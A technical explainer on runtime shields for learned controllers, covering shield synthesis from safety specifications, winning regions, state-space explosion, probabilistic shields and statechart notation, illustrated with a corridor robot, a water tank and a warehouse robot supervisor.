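# Runtime shields for learned controllers: supervisor design and state-space size

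## What is a runtime shield, and which of its sizes matter?

A runtime shield sits between a controller and the system it controls. It checks every action the controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Most current research on shields concerns learned controllers, which are trained policies, usually neural networks, that propose an action at each time step. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), this is because reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, offers no safety guarantee during or after training, even if unsafe actions carry a penalty.

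Terms vary between fields. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which alters the command as little as possible, and from runtime assurance, which switches to a trusted backup controller. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), writers on foundation models often use "supervisor" to mean an auxiliary model that critiques outputs and has no certificate. In the broad sense, a supervisor is any component that can block or replace the learned controller's action. A shield is a supervisor that was either synthesised by an algorithm from a safety specification or proved correct against one.

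### The control loop and the two placements

At each step, sensors measure the state of the environment and the learned controller proposes an action. The shield passes that action on or substitutes another, and the environment moves to its next state. For example, a robot might be driving down a corridor that ends in a wall. Its distance to the wall is between 0 and 9 cells, where 0 means contact, and its speed is between 0 and 3 cells per step. The controller can brake (lower the speed by one), hold the speed, or accelerate (raise it by one), and the robot then moves forward at the new speed.

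Suppose the robot is five cells from the wall at speed 2 and the controller favours accelerating. The robot would end the step two cells from the wall at speed 3. The lowest speed it could then brake to is 2, so it would hit the wall. A shield can prevent this before the controller chooses, by offering a list of safe actions that contains only "brake" and "hold". Or it can wait for the proposal and overwrite "accelerate" with, say, "hold". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding; later papers mostly write pre-shielding and post-shielding. (Some confusion is likely here, because Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use the same pair of words for shielding during training and shielding during deployment.)

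Offering a list leaves the final decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as input, as versions of several common algorithms do. Overwriting works with any controller, including one whose training has finished. Its drawback is that during training, a controller that proposed "accelerate" can receive the reward for "hold". Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward of its replacement. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, since the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the controller rank its actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

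A shield's placement has little effect on its size. The list of allowed actions contains exactly those that an overwriting shield would leave unchanged, and the same analysis of the environment produces both the list and the overwriting shield.

### Why the controller can stay a black box

Neither placement requires knowing how the controller works internally. The designers of a shield work out what could happen after every action in every state, so it doesn't matter how a network arrives at its proposal. Corsi and colleagues point out that they use the term "learned controller" in their definition only for convenience, and that any unverified controller would do.

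Verifying a neural network controller requires proving something about the network and the environment together, over every input the network might receive. Shield synthesis leaves out the network and uses an abstraction that covers only the safety-relevant part of the system. For this reason, Corsi and colleagues say that synthesis "usually" takes less computation than verifying the whole system. The shield also stays valid when the network is retrained.

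The robot needs the same shield whether its network has a thousand weights or a billion. But if it shares the corridor with five other moving robots, the analysis has to cover their positions too, which adds environment states and requires more computation.

### Where the idea came from

Control engineers had a version of this before learned controllers were common. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) summarises the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller overrides a more advanced one when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, a high-level controller can disable some actions of lower-level ones. Könighofer and colleagues place shielding within that framework.

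Runtime enforcement comes from computer security, where monitors halt an offending program, suppress or insert actions, or delay actions until they are known to be safe. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) observed that none of these methods suits a hardware circuit, which has to produce an output at every step. A circuit's shield has to correct a bad output immediately, without knowing what inputs come next. They introduced an algorithm that builds such a shield from a few critical properties and ignores the rest of the design. One of their examples is a traffic light at a crossing, with the rules that the two roads never have green together, that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that green never passes directly from one road to the other.

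Alshiekh and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning and added a model of the environment, which lets a shield act early. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. When it must start depends on how the car brakes, which the rule "do not drive over the cliff" does not specify. With the environment model added, the calculation must also account for the number of states in that model.

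### States, specifications and the most permissive shield

A state is everything the model records about one moment, and choosing what to record affects safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. Because distance alone is not enough, the robot's state is a pair of distance and speed. With 10 distances and 4 speeds, there are 10 × 4 = 40 states.

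A transition system lists, for every state and action, the set of states that may come next. The set has several members when the outcome depends on something the controller cannot control, such as a slippery floor. An environment model is a transition system, usually simplified, for the robot and its surroundings. A safety specification is a requirement whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. The robot's safety specification is "the distance is always greater than 0", or G(d > 0) in linear temporal logic, where G means "always". "The robot eventually reaches the charger" is not a safety specification, because no finite number of steps is enough to prove that the robot will never reach it.

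Of the 40 states, the four with distance 0 are violations. Four more are lost although the robot has touched nothing yet: distance 1 at speed 2 or 3, and distances 2 and 3 at speed 3. Even the hardest braking from there ends in the wall. The other 32 make up the winning region, the set of states from which a shield can keep the robot safe forever. (Synthesis tools find it by solving a safety game, a two-player game against the environment.)

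The shield has one rule, which is to permit a new speed v only if the distance is greater than the robot would cover by moving at speed v and then braking as hard as it can. That is v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 cells, so the distance must be more than 1 cell for speed 1, more than 3 for speed 2, and more than 6 for speed 3.

A shield that always braked would also be safe, but it would be useless, so researchers are interested in the most permissive shield, which allows every action that any correct shield could allow. For safety specifications of this absolute kind, a single most permissive safety controller exists whenever any safety controller does. It always leaves the system at least one permitted action, a property that Corsi and colleagues call nonblocking.

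This result does not extend to specifications that tolerate some probability of harm. For these, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can be both safe and most permissive. In their counterexample, chance leads to one of two states, each with a risky action that leads to harm, and the specification caps the probability of harm at 0.5. A controller stays within this limit if it takes the risky action in only one of the states, but exceeds it if it does so in both. A shield observes only a single path, so in either state it cannot tell which kind of controller it is supervising.

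### Three sizes

People who call a supervisor "small" or say it "does not scale" may mean any of three quantities. Description size is how much engineers write, measured in lines of a model, boxes in a diagram or formulas in a specification. Reachable state count is the number of states an analysis may have to explore. Deployed size is how much the running system stores, whether as a table, a circuit or a few lines of code.

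The robot shows how much these sizes can differ. Its description fits in a short paragraph, and the running shield needs three comparisons. The analysis covers all 40 states, because someone may switch the shield on at any moment. Adding 20 doors along the corridor, each of which may open or close at any time, adds 20 lines to the description and raises the state count to 40 × 2²⁰, about 42 million. The best shield still needs only three comparisons, because the doors are irrelevant to avoiding the wall. A tool that instead stored a verdict for each of the three actions in every state would need a table with about 126 million entries.

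History has a similar effect. Cano and colleagues study specifications that limit speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in a model that records only positions. A shield must remember one position for a speed limit, two for acceleration and three for jerk, including the current position, and they prove that less memory is not enough. With ten possible positions, there are up to 10, 100 and 1,000 histories respectively, although each step from speed to acceleration to jerk adds only one line to the specification.

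Published shields are also small by some measures and large by others. Alshiekh and colleagues treat a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Four short formulas specify these requirements, and the resulting game has 602 states. Apart from the valve timing, one sentence can describe the shield's effect: it opens the valve when the level gets too low, keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, and never opens it above 93 litres. The limit is 93 because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second can add 6 litres when there is no outflow, and the highest level allowed is 99. The algorithm directly outputs a state machine built on the game's states, which Alshiekh and colleagues interpreted to produce the short description.

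Bloem and colleagues measured circuits, so their figures are direct measurements of deployed size. They ran their tool on standard specification patterns, with a time bound on each requirement that something must happen. Each requirement below takes one line to write.

| Requirement | Time bound (steps) | States of the specification automaton | Synthesis time | Logic gates in the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
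| p happens | 256 | 259 | 33 s | 134 |
| q never happens, or p follows q | 256 | 259 | 34 s | 890 |
| after q, p comes before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s | 2,901 |
| after q, p comes before r | 14 | 16 | 38 s | 6,020 |
| after q, p comes before r | 16 | 18 | 377 s | 13,140 |

An automaton with 18 states produced a circuit almost a hundred times the size of the one produced from 259 states. In the last three rows of the table, two extra states roughly double the circuit each time. The tool was a proof of concept that nobody had optimised for circuit size, so the exact ratios mean little, but the table is good evidence against estimating deployed size from the size of the specification. Synthesis time is no easier to estimate. Two of the same group's specifications for a bus arbiter had automata with 12 states, and the tool finished one in 0.1 seconds and timed out on the other after an hour.

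*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that takes a short, readable model as input, computes a risk value for every state-action pair, and stores the values for use at run time. The library works on models that list each state explicitly, which its developers say restricts it to small state spaces.

Statecharts, a notation in which a state can contain other state machines, shorten the description, which helps the people who have to write and review it. There is no reason, on the evidence so far, to assume that they also reduce the reachable state count or the deployed size, so both have to be checked separately.

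### What the guarantee depends on

A proof that a shield is safe applies to the real environment only if the environment model includes everything the real environment can do. If the floor is wet and braking sometimes fails, the robot at distance 4 and speed 3 may slide to distance 1 at full speed, even though its starting state is safe in the model. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield automatically wins the game once the environment does something the model excludes, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after that.

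*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield built without a sound model. The shield models a simulated lunar lander, whose true dynamics have eight continuous dimensions, as a craft that moves one cell on a flat grid with every control action. The lander came down fast and safely on its pad in 87% of 200 simulated runs. That may well be useful, but it is an observed success rate, not a proven guarantee.

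A shield also depends on accurate sensing. If the robot is at distance 6 but its sensor reads 7, the rule permits speed 3, and a collision is then unavoidable. In TempestPy, the user writes the function that maps observations to model states. With a coarse model, that function has to round continuous readings, so it can introduce errors even if the synthesis is correct. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield also can't make up for a vision system that misclassifies an obstacle.

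A shield must also respond in time. Making three comparisons takes almost no time. The shields of Corsi and colleagues, which adapt to obstacles as a robot discovers them, needed between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which is fast enough for a slow robot but far too slow for a fast one. *Towards Safe World Models* says that engineers who bring runtime protection from software agents to this kind of controller must separately establish, among other things, that the protection responds quickly enough for the physical hazard and has the authority to intervene.

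Finally, the shield has to take over while safety is still possible. At distance 2 and speed 3, no action can save the robot. For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined fallback, such as braking or landing, or a restriction to the safest action available. TempestPy restricts the controller to the least risky actions. These measures may reduce the harm, but they don't restore the guarantee.

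## How is a shield computed, and where does state explosion enter?

Shield synthesis computes the allowed actions for every state from a safety specification and an environment model. The tool turns the specification into an automaton, combines it with the environment model into a game, removes every state from which the environment can force a violation, and lists the remaining actions. The water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand.

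### Building the game

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. A learned controller operates the valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. It has to meet four requirements:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

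X means "one step later", and a step is one second, so the last two lines make the valve keep each new setting for three seconds.

A safety automaton reads the water level and the valve setting at every step and moves to an error state as soon as a requirement fails. Its states need to record only the history that the requirements depend on. The level requirements depend on no history. The valve requirements depend on which of its two settings the valve is in and whether it has been there for one second, two seconds, or at least three, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 states, plus the error state.

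The environment model has 100 states, one for each litre of water level. Each second, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, and can fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. The model omits the heater, whose energy use doesn't affect safety. The controller has to learn how that energy use depends on the water level.

Each game state pairs one automaton state with one model state, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the failed pairs into a single error state and add one "paradise" state for everything the model excludes, so their game has 602 states.

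Some specifications don't enlarge the game. The corridor robot's rule, that its distance to the wall is always greater than 0, requires no memory. The rule's automaton has one state besides the error state, so the game has 40 states, the same number as the environment model.

### Removing the lost states

Let F be the set of game states that violate nothing, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may follow when the controller takes action a in state s. The winning region W is the largest set for which

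W = F ∩ { s : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ W }.

In words, a state belongs to W if it is safe now and the controller has at least one action that keeps the system in W whatever the environment does. W must be the largest such set, because the empty set also satisfies the equation and would give a shield that permits nothing. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula in this form, with the cells of a grid as states.

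W appears on both sides, so the tool has to approach it step by step. It starts with W₀ = F and computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = F ∩ { s : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

until a round removes nothing. The sets can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so this always ends.

For the robot, F contains the 36 states with a distance above 0. The first round removes distance 1 at speeds 2 and 3, and distance 2 at speed 3, because from these states the robot reaches the wall in the next step even if it brakes. The second round removes distance 3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which was already removed. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining 32 states are the winning region.

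The tank also takes two rounds. The automaton accepts levels from 1 to 99 litres, which leaves a litre of margin at each end. Working through the 98 one-litre bands in this range, the first round removes six states and the second removes three. In all nine the valve has moved recently, so the three-second rule dictates the next action:

| Valve | Seconds it must still keep its setting | Largest possible change | Lost levels | Lost states |
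|---|---|---|---|---|
| open for 1 s | 2 | +4 litres | above 95 | 4 |
| open for 2 s | 1 | +2 litres | above 97 | 2 |
| closed for 1 s | 2 | −2 litres | below 3 | 2 |
| closed for 2 s | 1 | −1 litre | below 2 | 1 |

Once W is known, the allowed actions follow from a single check:

Allowed(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }.

This is why the shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres. One second later the level could be above 95 with the valve open for only one second, and the table lists that state as lost. The shield also doesn't let an open valve close below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that closing the valve might not lead to a violation, since people might not draw any water in those three seconds. The shield still blocks the action because a violation is possible in the model.

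Designers can easily get the order of moves wrong. In the formula above, the controller commits to an action and the environment then picks the outcome. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the environment shows an observation first and the system responds, so each observation may have a different safe action. This makes the game easier for the system to win, but a shield computed for it is not valid on hardware that has to act before the observation arrives.

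### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is most permissive, a property they call minimal interference. Their proof constructs a second environment. If the shield blocks an action after some history, the environment player has a strategy in the game that forces a violation after that action, using only behaviour that the model permits. The second environment gives a positive probability to everything the model permits. It is consistent with the whole history, so the shield cannot rule it out.

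In this second environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the learner does afterwards, because a violation would show after finitely many steps and every finite sequence that the model permits has positive probability. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that fits the model.

However, this result compares the shield only with others that have to work in every environment the model covers, and the designers may know limits on the real environment that the model leaves out. If the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, three seconds add at most 4.5 litres and the valve could safely open at up to 94.5 litres. The shield still blocks opening above 93 litres, even though it is "minimally interfering" in the sense of the proof.

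The model can also permit too little. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because of the risk of explosion. No controller can meet both requirements when high water and methane occur together, so a shield exists only because the model assumes they never do. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

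Lastly, the proof treats every positive probability of violation as unacceptable, even one in a billion. Probabilistic shields, discussed below, give up this assumption.

### What the algorithm costs

According to Könighofer and colleagues, a tool can find the lost states in time linear in the size of the game graph. The tool starts from the violations and works backwards. Whenever a state is lost, it follows the transitions leading into that state and removes the actions they belong to. A state with no actions left is also lost. The tool handles each transition only once, so this is faster than checking every state again in every round.

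Shields for small games take little time to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues synthesised the tank's shield in less than a second. The shield for a robot on a 9 × 9 grid took 2 seconds. The robot had to avoid walls and could stand on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps.

Engineers usually describe a system with variables and rules rather than a game graph, and each state is one assignment of values to all the variables. The mine pump has three yes-or-no variables (high water, methane, pump), which give 2³ = 8 states. Thirty such variables give 2³⁰, or about a billion, and each additional one doubles the number. An algorithm that takes time linear in the size of the graph therefore takes time exponential in the number of variables.

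Even polynomial-time synthesis can become slow as variables are added. Georgescu and colleagues use GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. They note that GR(1) synthesis takes polynomial time, while synthesis for full linear temporal logic takes double-exponential time. However, the time is polynomial in the number of states in the game they solve. The game has one state for each assignment of the variables, so each added variable multiplies the number of states.

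The double exponential comes from translating formulas into automata. Könighofer (2025), in lecture slides on model checking, notes that the simple textbook translation always produces an automaton exponential in the size of the specification, and that a more efficient translation exists. The automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning one input can lead to several next states. A safety game needs a deterministic automaton, and the standard method for building one uses sets of the old states as the new states, which can add a second exponential. If a formula of size 5 gave 2⁵ = 32 states, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of them.

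That is an upper bound, and the tank's four formulas needed six states. But even an ordinary requirement can make the number of states grow at least exponentially. One example is "whenever the obstacle sensor fires, the brake is on exactly n steps later". The sensor may fire again before the first deadline, so the automaton must record whether the sensor fired at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ states, or about a million for n = 20. If the brake only has to come on at some point within n steps, the automaton needs just a countdown for the oldest open request, which takes about n states.

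### Where the states come from

Könighofer and colleagues say that state-of-the-art shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. A system doesn't have to be very complicated to reach that size.

Suppose several water tanks share one supply pipe and only one valve may be open at a time. The shield has to cover all the tanks together, because opening one valve now may keep another tank from filling when it needs to. Two tanks with 600 game states each have 600² = 360,000 joint states. Three have 216 million, and four have about 130 billion. Without the shared pipe, each tank could have its own game of about 600 states and the state counts would not multiply, so the coupling between components matters more than their number.

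Tools usually divide each continuous variable into intervals. With b intervals for each of d variables, the grid has bᵈ cells. To steer a simulated satellite around obstacles in two dimensions, Brorholt and colleagues used 420², or 176,400, cells. At the same resolution, a third variable would bring the grid to 74 million cells and a fourth to 31 billion.

Making the cells larger doesn't always help. The abstraction includes a transition from one cell to another if any single point in the first can reach the second, so a large cell inherits the dangers of all its points. Brorholt and colleagues also studied a pole balancing on a cart. A 30 × 30 grid over the pole's angle and angular velocity produced a shield, while with a 20 × 20 grid over the same two variables every cell came out unsafe. (They could leave out the cart's own position and speed, since the safety requirement concerned only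 the pole. With all four variables at 30 intervals each, there would have been 810,000 cells instead of 900.)

Finding the transitions between cells also takes time. For a bouncing ball on a grid of 520,000 cells, synthesis took 19 minutes when the tool sampled points from each cell, and 41 hours when it used an analysis guaranteed to find every transition. A change of coordinates can make such grids much smaller.

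A timer multiplies the state count by the number of values it can take. If the tank's valve had to keep its setting for 30 minutes instead of three seconds, the automaton would need 2 × 1,800 = 3,600 states and the game would need 360,000. The values of independent timers also multiply, so three one-minute timers that count in seconds have 60³ = 216,000 combinations.

Delayed observation increases the number of states. If the robot's readings arrive k steps late, the shield has only an old state and the k actions taken since then. Each combination counts as a separate state, so with three actions there are 40 × 3ᵏ of them. A delay of two steps gives 360 states, five steps give 9,720, and ten give about 2.4 million.

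Six robots in the corridor, each with its own distance and speed, have 40⁶ or about 4.1 billion joint states. A single shield supervising all six must evaluate 3⁶ = 729 joint actions in each state, or roughly 3 trillion state-action pairs. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate an arrangement that needs less computation, using two delivery drones. Their shield supervises only one drone and treats the other as an adversary trying to collide with it. The guarantee holds however the second drone flies, but the state must still include that drone's position. Giving each agent its own shield that observes only part of the system creates a distributed setting, in which most verification questions are undecidable.

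Under partial observation, sensors don't reveal the exact state, so the shield must track the set of states the system could be in. An action is safe only if it is safe in every state in that set. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is about 1.1 trillion for the robot's 40 states.

Usually only a few of these sets can occur. If the robot knows its speed exactly and its sensor narrows the distance to a run of neighbouring cells, there are 55 possible runs and 4 speeds, so 220 sets. Könighofer and colleagues write that computing policies under partial observation is hard or even undecidable in general, but that conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, are possible for non-trivial examples.

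These factors multiply. Adding a second robot, a one-minute timer and a two-step delay turns the robot's 40 states into 40 × 40 × 60 × 9 = 864,000. Omitting a variable divides the count by the number of values it can take. Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature and the delivery address as features that a drone's shield can ignore. Designers have to be sure that an omitted feature has no effect on safety.

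### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield is useless when every way of doing the task carries some risk. If the robot's brakes may fail on any step, in the worst case they fail on every step, so no state in which the robot is moving is safe. The winning region shrinks to the states in which the robot is parked, and the shield blocks every action that would move it.

A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process, an environment model that gives each possible outcome of an action a probability. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the designers choose a horizon of h steps (the length of a mission, say) and a tolerated risk ε. They need a finite horizon because an event with a small probability at every step becomes almost certain in the long run. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s. It is 1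 if s is unsafe. Otherwise x(s, 0) = 0, and

x(s, h) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield allows an action if its own sum is at most ε. The calculation takes time linear in the number of states, actions and steps. It therefore costs more than an absolute shield on the same model, and state explosion affects it in the same way.

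Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to fly past buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. With h = 20, the shields with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 let the drone pass between the buildings at a slightly larger distance from them. The shield with ε = 0 made it take the long way round. Smaller values of ε led to fewer crashes during training, and the drone learned fastest with the two shields that allowed some risk.

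The drone's total risk can exceed ε, because the shield checks at each step only whether the drone could still stay within ε by behaving as safely as possible from then on. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a limit of 0.1 over four steps and a risky action that a policy can take only once without exceeding the limit. If the action carries a 6% risk each time, for example, the shield allows it at the first step because the drone could avoid it afterwards. The shield allows it again at each later step for the same reason, so a controller that takes it four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%.

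Heck and colleagues work out when a shield does limit the overall risk. They call a shield safe if every controller, once shielded, reaches a bad state with probability at most ν, counted from the start. For ν = 0, the classical absolute shield is both safe and the most permissive. For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that is both, as the example with two risky branches showed.

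Many existing probabilistic shields do not guarantee the bound. A δ-shield, for example, compares the risk of each action with that of the safest available action and blocks the action if the difference (or, in another version, the ratio) is too large. Each comparison is local, and the shield does not add up the risks the controller has already taken. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield can allow behaviour that no safe policy would produce.

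At each step, the optimistic shield calculates how much riskier the controller's choice is than the safest one, weights the difference by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to a running total. This total may not exceed the risk limit ν minus the lowest achievable risk. In one example, ν is 0.2 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. A controller that chooses between a risky and a safe first action with equal probability uses 0.045 of this budget, so the shield lets it continue.

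The optimistic shield never blocks a safe controller, but it doesn't guarantee the bound, because it assumes the controller would have behaved perfectly on every path it didn't take. In the two-branch example, each branch has a probability of 0.5, so taking the risky action in either one adds 0.5 to the total risk. That is exactly the risk allowed, so the shield permits the action in both branches and the true risk is 1.

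The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the paths not taken. It guarantees the bound, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as the absolute shield, so it offered little advantage.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further controller. In the two-branch example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only in the left branch and another only in the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. They have no algorithm that produces one directly, but they can approach one step by step. Their procedure starts from the absolute shield and goes through a log of the controller's past choices. It adds a choice to the allowed ones only if the riskiest controller that the enlarged shield would permit still has a risk of at most ν. The shield is safe at every stage,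 so the designers can stop at any time.

The procedure can also run during operation, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, going left could unlock the risky action on the left and going right could unlock the one on the right, which would bring back the original problem.

The table gives some of their results for controllers that ignore safety, with a limit of 5%. The power model represents a device that serves requests on a limited battery, and the drone model a delivery task with obstacles and other drones.

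| Shield | Power model: risk | Power model: actions allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| absolute | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield (difference) | 47.9% | all | 0.1% | 21.1% |
| built from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| built during operation | 4.7% | 83.9% | 4.9% | 25.4% |

With the same limit, the δ-shield had no effect in one model and was nearly as strict as the absolute shield in the other. The constructed shields stayed within the limit in both models and allowed modestly more actions than the absolute shield, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

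They need more memory because whether they accept an action depends on the history and on what the controller would have done elsewhere. On the power model, which has 797 states, the absolute shield added 1.2 megabytes to the simulator's memory, and the shield built from a log added 391 megabytes. On another drone model with 87,000 states, the log-based shield added 126 megabytes. The deployed size of these shields depends on how many different histories they have had to record, so the number of states in the model is a poor predictor of it. A version that ignores the history needed only 26.5 megabytes on the power model and was almost as permissive there, but on the drone task in the table it allowed barely more than the absolute shield.

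## How do nested states and orthogonal regions shorten a supervisor's description?

The multiplication of states that enlarges safety games also makes ordinary state diagrams hard to use. A state diagram shows each state as a box and each change of state as an arrow labeled with the event that triggers it. In *Statecharts*, Harel (1987) argued that these diagrams don't suit complex systems because the number of states grows exponentially and the diagram puts them all on one level. He began developing a richer notation while consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries, and he illustrated it with his own digital wristwatch.

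Harel wanted to relax the requirement that a description explicitly show every combination of states. The system can still enter combinations that are not drawn in the statechart.

### The constructs

A nested state contains its own state machine, and exactly one of the inner states is active while the outer state is active. An arrow that starts at the border of the outer state applies to every state inside it, which Harel describes as the main way statecharts reduce the number of arrows. In the watch example, grouping the states in which an alarm is beeping replaces six arrows with two.

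Orthogonal regions are state machines inside one state that are all active at once. The full set of states active at one moment is called a configuration. If one region has two states and another has three, the system can be in 2 × 3 = 6 configurations, although the drawing shows only five states. If each region has a thousand states, a drawing of two thousand states describes a million configurations.

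Regions can influence each other in three ways. One event can change the state of several regions at once. A condition on an arrow can require another region to be in a particular state. An arrow can also generate a new event that all the other regions receive. This is called broadcast, and in Harel's version it takes no time, so one outside event may set off a chain of reactions within a single step.

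Finally, an arrow can lead to a history marker instead of a particular state. The system then returns to whichever inner state was active last. A plain H restores only one level of nesting, and H* restores every level below it.

Nested states and regions together form a tree. Supervisory control theory uses similar trees for synthesis, under the name of state tree structures.

### A robot supervisor with six regions

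In an invented example, a warehouse robot has a learned controller that proposes a speed and a direction at each step. The robot's supervisor has an outer state, Operating, with six regions, and a separate state, Stopped, in which the motors are off.

| Region | Substates | Number | Flat arrows replaced by one arrow in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle distance | clear, far, near, touching | 4 | 162 |
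| Localisation | good, poor, lost | 3 | 216 |
| Battery | normal, low, critical | 3 | 216 |
| Radio link | strong, weak, lost | 3 | 216 |
| Operator mode | automatic, manual | 2 | 324 |
| Brake | released, partial, full | 3 | 216 |

The drawing shows 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 18 substates, which combine into up to 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648 configurations. An ordinary state machine that multiplies out the regions needs one state for each reachable configuration. Rewriting a statechart as an ordinary machine is called flattening, although some researchers use the word for a translation that keeps the regions separate.

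The last column of the table follows from the same product. If arrows carry no conditions and only one region moves at a time, the arrow from "battery normal" to "battery low" applies in all 648 / 3 = 216 combinations of the other five regions' substates, so it replaces 216 arrows in the flat machine. If every region also moves only between neighbouring substates, the drawing needs 24 arrows inside the regions, and these replace 5,076 arrows in the flat machine.

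The supervisor also needs a stop command. The statechart needs only one arrow for this, from the border of Operating to Stopped, while the flat machine needs up to 648, one from each configuration. Using a single arrow is safer as well as more convenient. If an engineer later adds a fourth battery state, the arrow covers it automatically, but the flat machine gains 216 configurations, and the engineer has to remember to give each one a stop arrow.

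The border has to enclose the right states, though, because a robot state drawn outside Operating has no stop arrow unless it gets its own. Harel found that his watch's beeper test worked while the watch showed the time or date and while he was changing the settings, but not during the two-second wait in between, a gap the manual didn't mention. A statechart makes the scope of such a feature visible because the designer has to choose which state to attach it to.

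The 648 is an upper limit, because the regions may be coupled. Suppose "touching" always forces the brake to "full" in the same step and keeps it there. Then "touching" can't occur with the other two brake states, which rules out 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 configurations and leaves 540. Such coupling can reduce the count considerably, but the drawing doesn't show by how much.

History can increase the number of states. If the robot leaves Stopped through an H* marker, it resumes the exact configuration it was in before, so the flat machine needs a separate stopped state for each of the 648 configurations it might resume. That raises the total from 649 to as many as 648 + 648 = 1,296. If the supervisor stores only the operator mode, the total is 650. This is also safer, because the robot shouldn't resume with an old reading of the obstacle distance.

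### Nesting, reuse and regions save different things

Nesting alone reduces the number of arrows but not the number of states. If a machine has no regions and every submachine is drawn separately, it has exactly as many configurations as innermost states. For example, the corridor robot's 40 states could be grouped into two outer states, "parked" with 10 and "moving" with 30. One arrow from the border of "moving" would replace 30 arrows, but the diagram would still have the 40 original states, plus two boxes for the outer states.

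Reusing a submachine can save exponentially many states. Yannakakis (2000), in *Hierarchical State Machines*, describes a counter built in levels. Each level contains two boxes, and both boxes stand for the whole machine of the level below. Running through a level means running through the lower machine, taking one connecting step, and running through the lower machine again. The length therefore follows the rule

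Lᵢ = 2Lᵢ₋₁ + 1, with L₁ = 1,

which gives Lₙ = 2ⁿ − 1. The description grows in proportion to n, but the flat machine is a path of 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,575 steps.

More generally, reusing machines of at most n states each to a nesting depth of m can produce on the order of nᵐ flat states. Reuse shortens the description only when parts of the system behave identically, as when a robot runs the same reconnection routine from several places. According to Wąsowski's *Succinctness of Hierarchical State Diagrams in Absence of Message Passing* (2004), common engineering notations, including UML (the Unified Modeling Language, a standard for software diagrams), don't generally allow nested states to be shared in this way. As a possible extension, Harel's original article discusses parameterised states, which would let a designer draw a thousand identical telephones once.

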